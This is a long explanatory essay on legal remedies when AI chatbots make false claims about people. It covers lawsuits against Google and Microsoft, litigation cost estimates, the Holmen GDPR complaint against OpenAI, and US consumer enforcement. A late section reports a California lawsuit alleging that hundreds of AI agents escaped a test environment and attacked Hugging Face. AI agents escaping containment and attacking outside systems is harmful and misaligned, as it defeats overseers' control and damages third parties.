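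The first summary cited four web pages. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that none of them mentioned Wolf River, but the complaint alleges this only about the attorney general's announcement and a radio station's report. It alleges that the other two, a newspaper article and a customer review, did not mention a lawsuit against Wolf River or support various other accusations. Google's model may therefore have combined real criticism of Wolf River with a real lawsuit against other companies. If so, Google can defend some of the milder statements about unhappy customers, but not the claim that Wolf River was sued.

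Walters admitted he had suffered no harm, and the known readers of the statements about Keene were mostly people who knew him. Wolf River can identify customers who said they left because of the false report.

| Date in March 2025 | What the customer did | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cancelled a home solar contract | $39,680 |
| 4 | Refused a proposal | $26,400 |
| 5 | Cancelled a larger solar contract | $150,000 |
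| 11 | A non-profit cancelled solar and lighting projects | $174,044 |

These add up to about $390,000. The customer who cancelled on March 5 did so even after Wolf River's chief executive had told them the report was false.

### From $390,000 to $210 million

Wolf River's complaint asks for "in excess of $50,000" on each of three defamation counts, but Minnesota's rules require that wording instead of a figure for larger unliquidated claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) gives the company's actual demands. A letter served with the complaint put the damage for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. By June 2025, Wolf River's estimate was between $110 million and $210 million.

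Even the lower figure is about 280 times the value of the four lost deals. Some gap is expected, because most people who read that a company is in trouble don't call it. But a court normally awards lost profit, not the full price of a cancelled contract. If Wolf River keeps 20% of the price as profit, an invented but plausible figure, losing the four deals cost it about $78,000. To prove much more, it will need an expert to estimate how many unknown customers it lost and to separate the effect of the summaries from everything else that affected sales. That separation will be difficult because the American home solar market shrank sharply in 2024.

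Presumed damages could fill part of the gap. A government lawsuit over consumer fraud is almost certainly a matter of public concern, so under *Gertz* Wolf River would have to prove actual malice to get presumed damages. It has some evidence of that. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), the company tried Google's correction tools without success before it sued. Google says it "acted quickly to fix it" once it knew of the problem, but PPC Land reports that a search on November 11, 2025, eight months after Google received the complaint, still produced the false claim about a lawsuit.

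### Google's missed deadline

Google wanted the case in federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that large companies often do, partly because they fear that state courts favour local businesses and partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases. Google could move the case because the parties came from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake, but it had to ask within 30 days of receiving a document that showed this.

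Google received the $24.7 million letter on March 14, 2025, and filed to move the case to federal court on June 9, about eight weeks too late. It argued that such a letter did not trigger the filing deadline, citing a case in which lawyers had recommended a settlement figure. Judge Jeffrey Bryan disagreed because Wolf River's letter stated its losses "specifically and unambiguously". On January 9, 2026, he sent the case back to Minnesota state court. Federal law generally doesn't allow an appeal from such an order.

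The parties thus spent seven months on a question unrelated to whether the summaries were false. The case appears to be still pending, with no later ruling known. Wolf River could bear the delay more easily than most claimants because its own general counsel signed the complaint, and it later added an outside firm. Nina Brown, a professor of media law at Syracuse University, told reporters that companies will probably settle cases where they are vulnerable, as Meta did with Starbuck. If she is right, the best-documented claims are the least likely to produce a precedent.

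### Battle's Microsoft account

Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, the other man, Jeffrey Battle, belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The veteran sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023 and asked for the false information to be removed permanently.

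No court has considered whether Microsoft defamed Battle, because the terms of service for his Microsoft account include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The reasoning is in the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). Battle opened the account in December 2003, and Microsoft later added the clause. It covers "any claim or controversy" about Microsoft's services, including Bing and the Copilot chatbot, under any legal theory. Microsoft updates the terms every 12 to 18 months and shows users a notice that they must click past to keep using their accounts.

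Microsoft's records showed that Battle had clicked "Next" on October 12, 2023, three months after he sued. He accused the company of imposing new arbitration terms during the lawsuit. Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby found no evidence of trickery and held that he had also accepted the August 2022 version of the terms. She put the lawsuit on hold until the arbitration ends. Haynes Boone found no sign on the court's docket that the arbitration had ended.

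The judge wrote that Battle's claims arose from his use of Bing and Copilot. A lawyer could have made the better argument that the harm to his reputation came from other people's use of them, and would have happened even if he had never touched a computer. Courts also disagree about how far arbitration clauses reach. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit, whose decisions bind Maryland's federal courts, let a television company rely on a clause in a customer's old mobile phone contract after the phone company became its affiliate. The Ninth Circuit refused to do so on similar facts. *Microsoft Calls For Arbitration In Edge Privacy Suit Appeal* (Riley, 2026) reports that a Washington state judge let a privacy suit against Microsoft proceed after a federal judge had sent parallel claims to arbitration.

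Someone who has never accepted the terms has not agreed to arbitrate, although Griggsby did not need to discuss this. But many of the people chatbots describe also use them. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have contained an arbitration clause that covers claims from before the user signed up and allows 30 days to opt out. A woman who opens an account to check what ChatGPT writes about her may therefore give up her right to sue in court over the answer.

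Arbitration is not necessarily worse for the claimant. An arbitrator can award the same damages as a court, and under consumer rules the company pays most of the fees. Microsoft has promised in its terms to pay all of them for claims of up to $75,000. But there is no jury and almost no right to appeal, and the claimant usually gets less access to the company's records. Microsoft's clause also rules out class actions. The decision is private and sets no precedent, so the outcome of Battle's case would not guide other people whom Bing confuses with criminals.

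### The price of each stage

Nobody seems to have published a reliable budget for suing an AI company, but three American estimates give a rough idea. In 2013, Paula Hannaford-Agor and Nicole Waters of the National Center for State Courts asked trial lawyers how many hours each stage of a typical case took, and used the answers to calculate median costs through trial. These were $43,000 for a car accident, $88,000 for an employment dispute and $122,000 for professional malpractice. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since. The survey did not cover defamation cases, which probably resemble malpractice cases more than car accident cases because they need experts and many hours of legal argument.

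The other two estimates are of defendants' costs. David Keating of the Institute for Free Speech calculated in 2022 what it costs to defeat a meritless defamation suit at an early stage. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, has collected lawyers' estimates of the cost of defending claims over online content.

| Stage | Main expense | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Court fee | $405 in federal court |
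| Motion to dismiss | Legal research and written argument | $21,000–$55,000 (Keating); $15,000–$80,000 (Engine) |
| Discovery | Document review and sworn testimony | $100,000 to over $500,000 (Engine) |
| Experts | Reports and testimony | Often several hundred dollars an hour for each expert |
| Trial | Lawyers' preparation and court time | A third to half of all the lawyers' hours (Hannaford-Agor and Waters) |

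Both groups that studied defendants' costs want laws that would spare defendants those costs, so their figures may be high. A claimant may also spend less than a large company does. But a claimant suing an AI company has to understand how its model works. Walters had no expert to rebut OpenAI's, and he lost on negligence.

### Who pays the lawyers

In most countries the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal fees. In the United States each side normally pays its own, whoever wins. The Supreme Court justified this rule in 1967 on the grounds that lawsuits are always uncertain and that poorer people might not dare to sue if losing meant paying the other side's lawyers. The rule protects a claimant who loses, but a claimant who spends $140,000 to win $50,000 still ends up $90,000 worse off.

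Some statutes make exceptions. Wolf River has added a claim under Minnesota's deceptive trade practices law, which lets a judge award legal fees if the defendant knew its conduct was deceptive. The law also lets a defendant recover fees from a claimant who knew the claim was groundless.

A claimant who can't pay by the hour may find a lawyer who works for a share of the award, usually between a third and 40%, and gets nothing if the case fails. Because of that risk, the lawyer looks for large damages, clear evidence and a defendant that can pay. AI companies like Google can easily pay, but most people defamed by a chatbot don't have large damages.

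The claimant's greatest financial risk comes from laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits meant to silence a critic through legal costs rather than to win. Most US states now have such a law. The stronger ones let a defendant ask for dismissal within weeks, stop most discovery in the meantime, and require the claimant to show some evidence for each element of the claim. If she can't, she pays the defendant's legal fees. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Stormy Daniels's defamation claim against Donald Trump under Texas's law and ordered her to pay him about $293,000.

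These laws generally cover only speech about matters of public concern. Minnesota Star Tribune's *Court of Appeals* describes a patient who invoked Minnesota's version after a dentist sued her over her Google reviews. The trial judge held that the reviews were not of public concern, and the appeals court let the suit continue. By that standard, a chatbot's false story about a private person's debts might not be covered, but a summary about a consumer-fraud lawsuit probably would be. An AI company would also have to persuade the court that generated text is an exercise of free speech, which Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether these state laws apply in federal court, so a defendant that moves a case there may lose the protection of these laws.

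### A claim worth $50,000

Suppose this time that the job applicant whom a chatbot falsely accuses of embezzling from a charity finds out, and that the employer will testify. She is a private person who lost $30,000 in pay before she found similar work, and a jury would add $20,000 for distress, for a total of $50,000. The costs and chances below are assumptions. The lawsuit's total cost of $140,000 falls between the inflation-adjusted 2013 medians for employment and malpractice cases.

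| Stage | Her cost | Chance of succeeding at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint and motion to dismiss | $20,000 | 60% |
| Discovery, experts and summary judgment | $60,000 | 60% |
| Trial | $60,000 | 50% |

Assume also that each side pays its own lawyers, that nobody settles or appeals, and that she continues until she wins or loses. Her chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18%, so her expected award is $9,000. She always pays for the first stage, has a 60% chance of reaching the second and a 36% chance of reaching the third:

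$20,000 + (0.6 × $60,000) + (0.36 × $60,000) = $77,600

On average she loses $68,600. The percentages are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on them, because she would lose $90,000 even if she were certain to win. With these odds, she would need an award of about $431,000 to break even.

A lawyer working for 40% of the award could expect to earn $3,600 for $77,600 worth of work and expenses. To break even, the lawyer would need an award of about $1.08 million, which helps explain why a company that claims to have lost $110 million can find a lawyer and a job applicant can't.

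Even if a lawyer took the case anyway for 40% of the award, the plaintiff would still face the risk from an anti-SLAPP law. If half of her early defeats came with an order to pay the company $50,000, she would on average receive $5,400 from the award and pay $10,000, a net loss of $4,600.

A settlement could change the result. If the company paid $40,000 as soon as she survived the motion to dismiss, she would gain $4,000 on average, ignoring the SLAPP risk. The company might agree, because discovery would cost it more than $40,000. But its lawyers know that a trial would cost her $60,000 for an even chance of $50,000, so her threat to go to trial isn't very credible. A company with a billion users also has reason not to become known for settling.

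Arbitration looks better than court on these figures. If the company paid the fees and arbitration cost her $15,000 in total, a 40% chance of winning $50,000 would leave her $5,000 ahead on average. Many consumer lawyers dislike arbitration clauses, with good reason, but someone with a claim of that size might be better off under one.

Small-claims courts are the obvious alternative, but many don't hear libel cases. Minnesota's don't, and neither does the British Columbia tribunal where Moffatt won his claim against Air Canada at little cost. California's do, but an individual can win at most $12,500 there.

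### The German scale and English costs

German law sets court fees and a standard scale of lawyers' fees according to the amount in dispute. The loser normally pays the court fees and both sides' lawyers' fees on that scale. If each side wins in part, the court divides the costs between them, as it did with Google and the Munich publishers. For a €50,000 claim, a full first trial costs about €4,060 including tax for each side's lawyer and about €1,900 in court fees, so a claimant who loses everything owes around €10,000.

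If the job applicant had the same 18% chance of winning €50,000 in Germany, her expected award would be €9,000 and her expected bill about €8,200. The claim would be roughly worth bringing, while the American one would lose her a lot of money. However, German courts award money for injured reputation only in serious cases, and usually in modest amounts. The standard fee also barely covers a specialist's work, so many media lawyers charge by the hour, and a client who wins can't recover the amount above the standard fee. A court order to stop the statement is usually a more realistic aim than money.

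England combines a loser-pays rule with fees closer to American ones. A 2008 Oxford study found that a defamation case in England and Wales cost around 140 times the average elsewhere in Europe, excluding Ireland, the next most expensive country. The study is old, but libel cases in England are still expensive. When Rebekah Vardy lost her case against Coleen Rooney in 2022, the judge ordered her to pay 90% of Rooney's costs, which Rooney later put at more than £1.8 million.

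Winners in England typically recover only part of their legal costs. If each side spent £150,000 and the winner recovered two-thirds, a claimant awarded £50,000 would break even, and one who lost would face a total bill of £250,000. Insurance can cover the other side's costs, and a defamation claimant who wins can still recover the premium from the defendant. But insurers want a strong case, and the job applicant would first have to show serious harm to her reputation.

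### Cheaper claims and accurate answers

The American figures are a reason to make suing cheaper. If a lawsuit only makes sense when the claim is worth several hundred thousand dollars, AI companies pay for almost none of their routine errors about ordinary people. Most of those errors will never reach a judge, so nine suits in three years is weak evidence that they are rare.

But people whom a chatbot has described *accurately* could use a cheaper procedure too. An answer about a small business earns a search company perhaps a few cents, while even an early dismissal may cost it $20,000 or more. The cheaper procedure would therefore add to the incentive that warnings already create to delete true answers along with false ones. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects liability to make AI search products cautious, so that they stop naming businesses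 whose identity is ambiguous. That would hurt honest companies with common names.

Customers would also lose useful information. Minnesota's attorney general did sue several solar companies, and someone about to sign a contract with one of them should know that. If Google had responded to Wolf River by removing every mention of lawsuits from summaries about solar installers, it would have protected the companies the state had accused of fraud along with Wolf River.

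The danger is real but easy to exaggerate. Since 2014 Europeans have been able to ask Google, free of charge, to remove search results about them that are outdated or irrelevant, and Google has refused roughly half of the requests. However, these refusals seldom lead to large awards, and Google might refuse fewer requests if they did.

An inexpensive procedure for obtaining corrections would carry less risk than one for obtaining damages. It could be limited to statements that an official record can settle, such as whether the attorney general has sued a company. Wolf River would have won quickly on that point, and a claim from a company the state had sued would have failed just as quickly. Claimants could pay a small fee, refundable if they were right, to discourage false complaints in bulk. Some states already limit damages when publishers correct their errors. In North Dakota, a prompt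 correction generally limits damages to provable economic loss, while in Texas it rules out only punitive damages, and only if the publisher did not act with actual malice.

Such a procedure would have suited Battle, whose main evidence was another man's conviction. It would help the job applicant much less, because she needs a correction less than she needs $30,000, and the employer has already hired someone else.

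## The Holmen complaint against OpenAI: action by regulators and attorneys general

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and anyone can seek a correction by complaining to a public authority about a breach, without paying a fee. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained in March 2025 because ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons. His complaint was still pending in November 2026. American regulators and state attorneys general can also act without an injured claimant, but their powers are better suited to a company's false advertising than to its chatbot's false answers.

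### An invented murder

Holmen comes from Trondheim, has three sons, and has never faced a criminal charge. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Vienna privacy group noyb filed for him, he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT replied that two boys aged 7 and 10 had died in a pond near the family's home in December 2020, and that Holmen had received a 21-year sentence for murdering them and trying to murder their brother.

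ChatGPT got Holmen's hometown and number of sons right, and the age gap it gave between the two boys was close to the real one. A model might guess Trondheim from a Norwegian name, since it is one of the country's largest cities, but it would be less likely to guess three sons correctly. The complaint doesn't establish where these details came from. They made the story easier to believe, and Holmen feared that someone would believe it. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire", he told reporters, as quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. He wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply.

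An American defamation claim would probably fail before a court considered fault, because Holmen typed the question himself and the complaint identifies no one else who read the answer. He would also struggle to show standing to seek damages in federal court. The GDPR does not require him to show that anyone else read the answer or that it damaged his reputation.

### The accuracy principle

Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Individuals can also demand correction under Article 16 and, in some circumstances, erasure under Article 17. The company normally has a month to respond. noyb relied only on Article 5(1)(d), though the orders it requested would have much the same effect as correction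 and erasure under the other two articles.

The GDPR requires the company to demonstrate that it complies, so the burden of proof differs from that in negligence, even though the word "reasonable" makes the two standards sound alike. Walters had to prove negligence himself, and he lost partly because he had no expert to show what OpenAI should have done.

Disclaimers also protect OpenAI less here than in *Walters*, where its warnings helped it on almost every issue. noyb cites the warnings as an admission that the product can't meet the accuracy principle. In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities considered them useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. That opinion does not bind the authority handling Holmen's case.

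OpenAI could argue that an invented murder is not personal data about Holmen. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, considers this the harder preliminary question and thinks the answer depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT's reply gave a full name and a real hometown in the style of a news summary, so it should count as personal data under that test. A right to correct false information would also make little sense if the law did not cover false information.

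OpenAI also could not avoid these duties by presenting itself as a mere host. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the liability exemptions for neutral intermediaries do not displace GDPR obligations, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe Data Protection January 2026* (2026). That case concerned adverts on a website, for which the argument for exemption was stronger than for text generated by a company's own model.

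### An association acting for one person

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a non-profit group file a complaint on a person's behalf if that person authorises it. Because noyb supplies the lawyers, the complainant does not need a large claim or a lawyer willing to take the financial risk of bringing it.

Some regulators have resisted this arrangement. The Belgian authority dismissed a noyb complaint about a broadcaster's cookie banner because it thought noyb, not the individual, was behind the complaint. It found that noyb had sent its own staff to websites noyb already considered unlawful so that they could become complainants. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* explains that an authority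 must now prove abuse before dismissing such a case. The law firm, which writes for businesses, warns that any activist group could copy noyb's method.

Holmen is a more convincing complainant than those staff members, because the answer was about him and he had already complained to OpenAI. But an association could use the same method for generated text, by querying a chatbot about thousands of people and offering to represent those the chatbot had described inaccurately. Most of them would have no claim for damages under American law.

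noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict its use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to impose a fine. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT’s defamatory AI hallucinations* notes. An authority has discretion over all this. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach need not always impose a fine or another corrective measure.

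### From Oslo to Dublin

A company with its main EU office in one country deals mostly with that country's data protection authority, which leads any cross-border case. OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023 and made its Irish subsidiary the provider of ChatGPT to European users from February 15, 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* describes this as an apparent effort to reduce regulatory friction.

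noyb tried to keep Holmen's case out of Ireland. It named OpenAI's American company as the respondent and argued that the Dublin office, for which it had found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mainly handled sales and did not control the model. The case went to Ireland anyway. noyb lists an update from the Irish authority, by then in charge, on June 30, 2025, and nothing since.

An earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong, took the same route. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, only block it, and that doing so would also block other information about the person. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the group filed the complaint in Austria in April 2024, and it reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025. No decision is known.

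The Irish authority may be overloaded. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* states that the authority had 16,160 new cases that year and concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority. It does use its powers against large companies, and fined TikTok €530 million in 2025. From April 2027, EU rules will generally give authorities 15 months for a cross-border investigation, with a possible 12-month extension. Holmen has already waited more than 15 months.

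The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes another complaint against OpenAI, from a person who wanted to see the data the company held about them. They complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023. The Irish commission took over in April 2024 and first wrote to OpenAI that September. In October OpenAI sent a copy of the personal data it held, with some information about how it trains its models. The complainant said they were still dissatisfied, and OpenAI wrote again to explain that it had no index for looking up a person in its training data. The commission then asked the complainant to object by a deadline if the dispute was not settled, heard nothing, and closed the case in May 2025 as "amicably resolved". The record mentions no fine or compensation.

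Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Spain, Poland, France and several German states had already begun examining ChatGPT in 2023, Poland after a security researcher complained about false biographical details. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly for inaccuracy. But a court later annulled the fine, and PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI’s €15M fine and it wasn’t even close* reports that Italy had imposed it nine months after Ireland became the lead authority.

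### Correcting a model or blocking its answer

noyb wants OpenAI to adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. The best public account of why this is difficult comes from a Canadian investigation, in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Training changes billions of numerical weights many times over, and each change depends on the earlier ones. OpenAI told the investigators that the effect of one piece of text spreads across the weights and that it keeps no record of which text changed which weight. It therefore has no entry for Holmen to edit. If the model made up the murder from common patterns in crime reporting, no false sentence about him may exist in the training text either.

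OpenAI described several measures it can take when it has confirmed that an answer is false and that the complainant is the person described.

| Measure | Effect on later answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Makes the correct answer more likely | May fail when a user words the question differently |
| Blocking a name | Stops answers about the person | Also stops true answers |
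| Blocking one detail about a public figure | Leaves other information available | Won't catch a new invention |
| Prompting a web search | Bases the answer on current web pages | Depends on what those pages contain |

The investigators did not test how well each measure works, so the weaknesses are partly inferred. They did identify a gap in all the measures. OpenAI acts only if it can link the information to the person complaining, which may be impossible for someone with a common name.

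Whether blocking satisfies the GDPR remains undecided. Article 5(1)(d) accepts either erasure or correction, which helps OpenAI. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people's data rights apply to its inputs and outputs. On that view, reliably blocking the output is close to erasure. noyb fears that the false story may remain in the model. The European Data Protection Board has said that whether a model contains personal data must be judged case by case.

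A block is probably enough for Holmen, a private person who gains little from having a chatbot describe him accurately. ChatGPT may also have stopped repeating the story, since noyb accepts that the addition of web search made repetition less likely. A block is a poor remedy for the public figure with the wrong birthday, who wanted ChatGPT to give the correct date. Because OpenAI can now block single details and prompt a web search, it will find it harder to argue that removing a whole name is the most it can reasonably do.

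### The Canadian findings

The Canadian regulators, unlike the Irish, have finished their case. It began with one person's complaint in April 2023, which the federal privacy commissioner replaced a month later with a joint investigation by four offices. In their report, published on May 6, 2026, three of the four found that OpenAI had broken accuracy rules. Quebec made no finding on accuracy because its rule applies only when a company uses the information to make a decision about someone.

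The law the regulators enforce requires information to be only as accurate as its purpose needs, so a wedding speech can contain more errors than a check on a job applicant. They objected that users couldn't tell which purposes ChatGPT was accurate enough for. OpenAI had never measured the general accuracy of its answers about people. Its disclaimer was in small grey type below the question box, away from the answer. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly named an academic as a participant in a research project and repeated the claim when the investigators questioned it.

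OpenAI has since published such measurements. On one test of questions about people, without web access, its models' accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70%. On newer tests, GPT-5-Thinking had hallucination rates between 0.7% and 3.7%. Because the tests differ, these figures don't show how much the models improved. The tests also rely on people about whom public facts exist, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate the models are about someone like Holmen.

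The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which can only make recommendations, classed the complaint as "conditionally resolved" because of commitments OpenAI had made. Its *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists these, including clearer notices and quarterly progress reports. OpenAI disputed most of the findings. It had already retired one of the two models at issue in July 2024 and the other in April 2025, so neither was available in ChatGPT when the regulators ruled.

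### Deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so public enforcement relies mostly on consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers in a way that affects their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone lost money.

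State attorneys general enforce similar laws. A private person can sue under California's unfair competition law only after losing money or property, but the attorney general can sue without showing that anyone did, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. The problem in *TransUnion* doesn't arise, because the government is enforcing its own law.

These powers work well against a company that exaggerates how accurate its product is. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI summaries of patient records had a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state thought the figure was probably wrong. The company denied this and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain its measurements to customers. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing had found it only 53% accurate. Neither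 case required proof that a particular output had hurt someone.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what Scripps News called "deceptive safety claims" (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident that July, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant monitoring, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

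The state also claims that the unsafe testing is itself a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and wants the court to end it. Neither the statements about safety nor the testing involved a false answer from ChatGPT about a person. To use the deception theory for Holmen, an attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had misled consumers about ChatGPT's accuracy. OpenAI's disclaimers would be a better defence against that claim than against defamation, because consumer law protects the user, who sees the disclaimers. An attorney general would have a more promising case against Google over its public assurances about AI Overviews.

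The state also has procedural advantages over people like Starbuck. It pays no filing fee, and it could issue subpoenas before it sued. The subpoenas may have produced less than Bonta hoped, since he accuses OpenAI of answering them with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

### When the answer itself is false

A chatbot's false answer can be deceptive under ordinary consumer law if a business uses the chatbot to sell something. Air Canada's wrong statement about its own fares would be a clear example. ChatGPT's story about Holmen wasn't used to sell anything, so a regulator would more likely have to argue that it was unfair. Unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh.

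In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for records, including records of complaints that its models had made false or disparaging statements about people. Such a demand is an early step in an investigation and does not establish a violation. American governments can punish misleading adverts fairly freely, but a case over a model's answers about a person or an election would face a stronger First Amendment defence because those answers are not adverts.

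Officials can sometimes get an error fixed without bringing a case. In 2024 xAI's Grok gave users false information that the deadline for changing presidential candidates had passed in nine states. After five state election chiefs wrote to Elon Musk, Grok began directing voters to an official website. A voter could not easily have sued over that error, and data protection law wouldn't have covered it because the information wasn't about a person.

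The EU has stronger powers to address such errors. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. Services in that category must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, and can be fined up to 6% of global turnover.

### Political pressure

Public enforcement gives elected officials some influence over what chatbots may say. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the rankings might be a deceptive business practice. But such a ranking is an opinion, and Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

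Federal and state officials may also disagree about which version of an answer is deceptive. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI companies alter "truthful outputs". A state could then require a company to change an answer the state considers biased, while the federal government treats the changed answer as deceptive. The risk of such a conflict is much smaller for statements that can be checked against an official record, so regulators would do better to start with those.

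### Money for the person described

Fines and civil penalties go to public funds, so Holmen would receive nothing if Ireland fined OpenAI. He could sue separately in Norway for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice has held that a breach alone does not justify compensation, but that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, which need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Holmen's fear that his neighbours might read the story could therefore support a claim without proof that any of them had.

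Holmen should not expect much in damages. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 each for people who had lost control of their data in a leak of Facebook users' phone numbers. A false accusation that he killed his children ought to bring far more than that, but perhaps still less than a contested case against OpenAI would cost.
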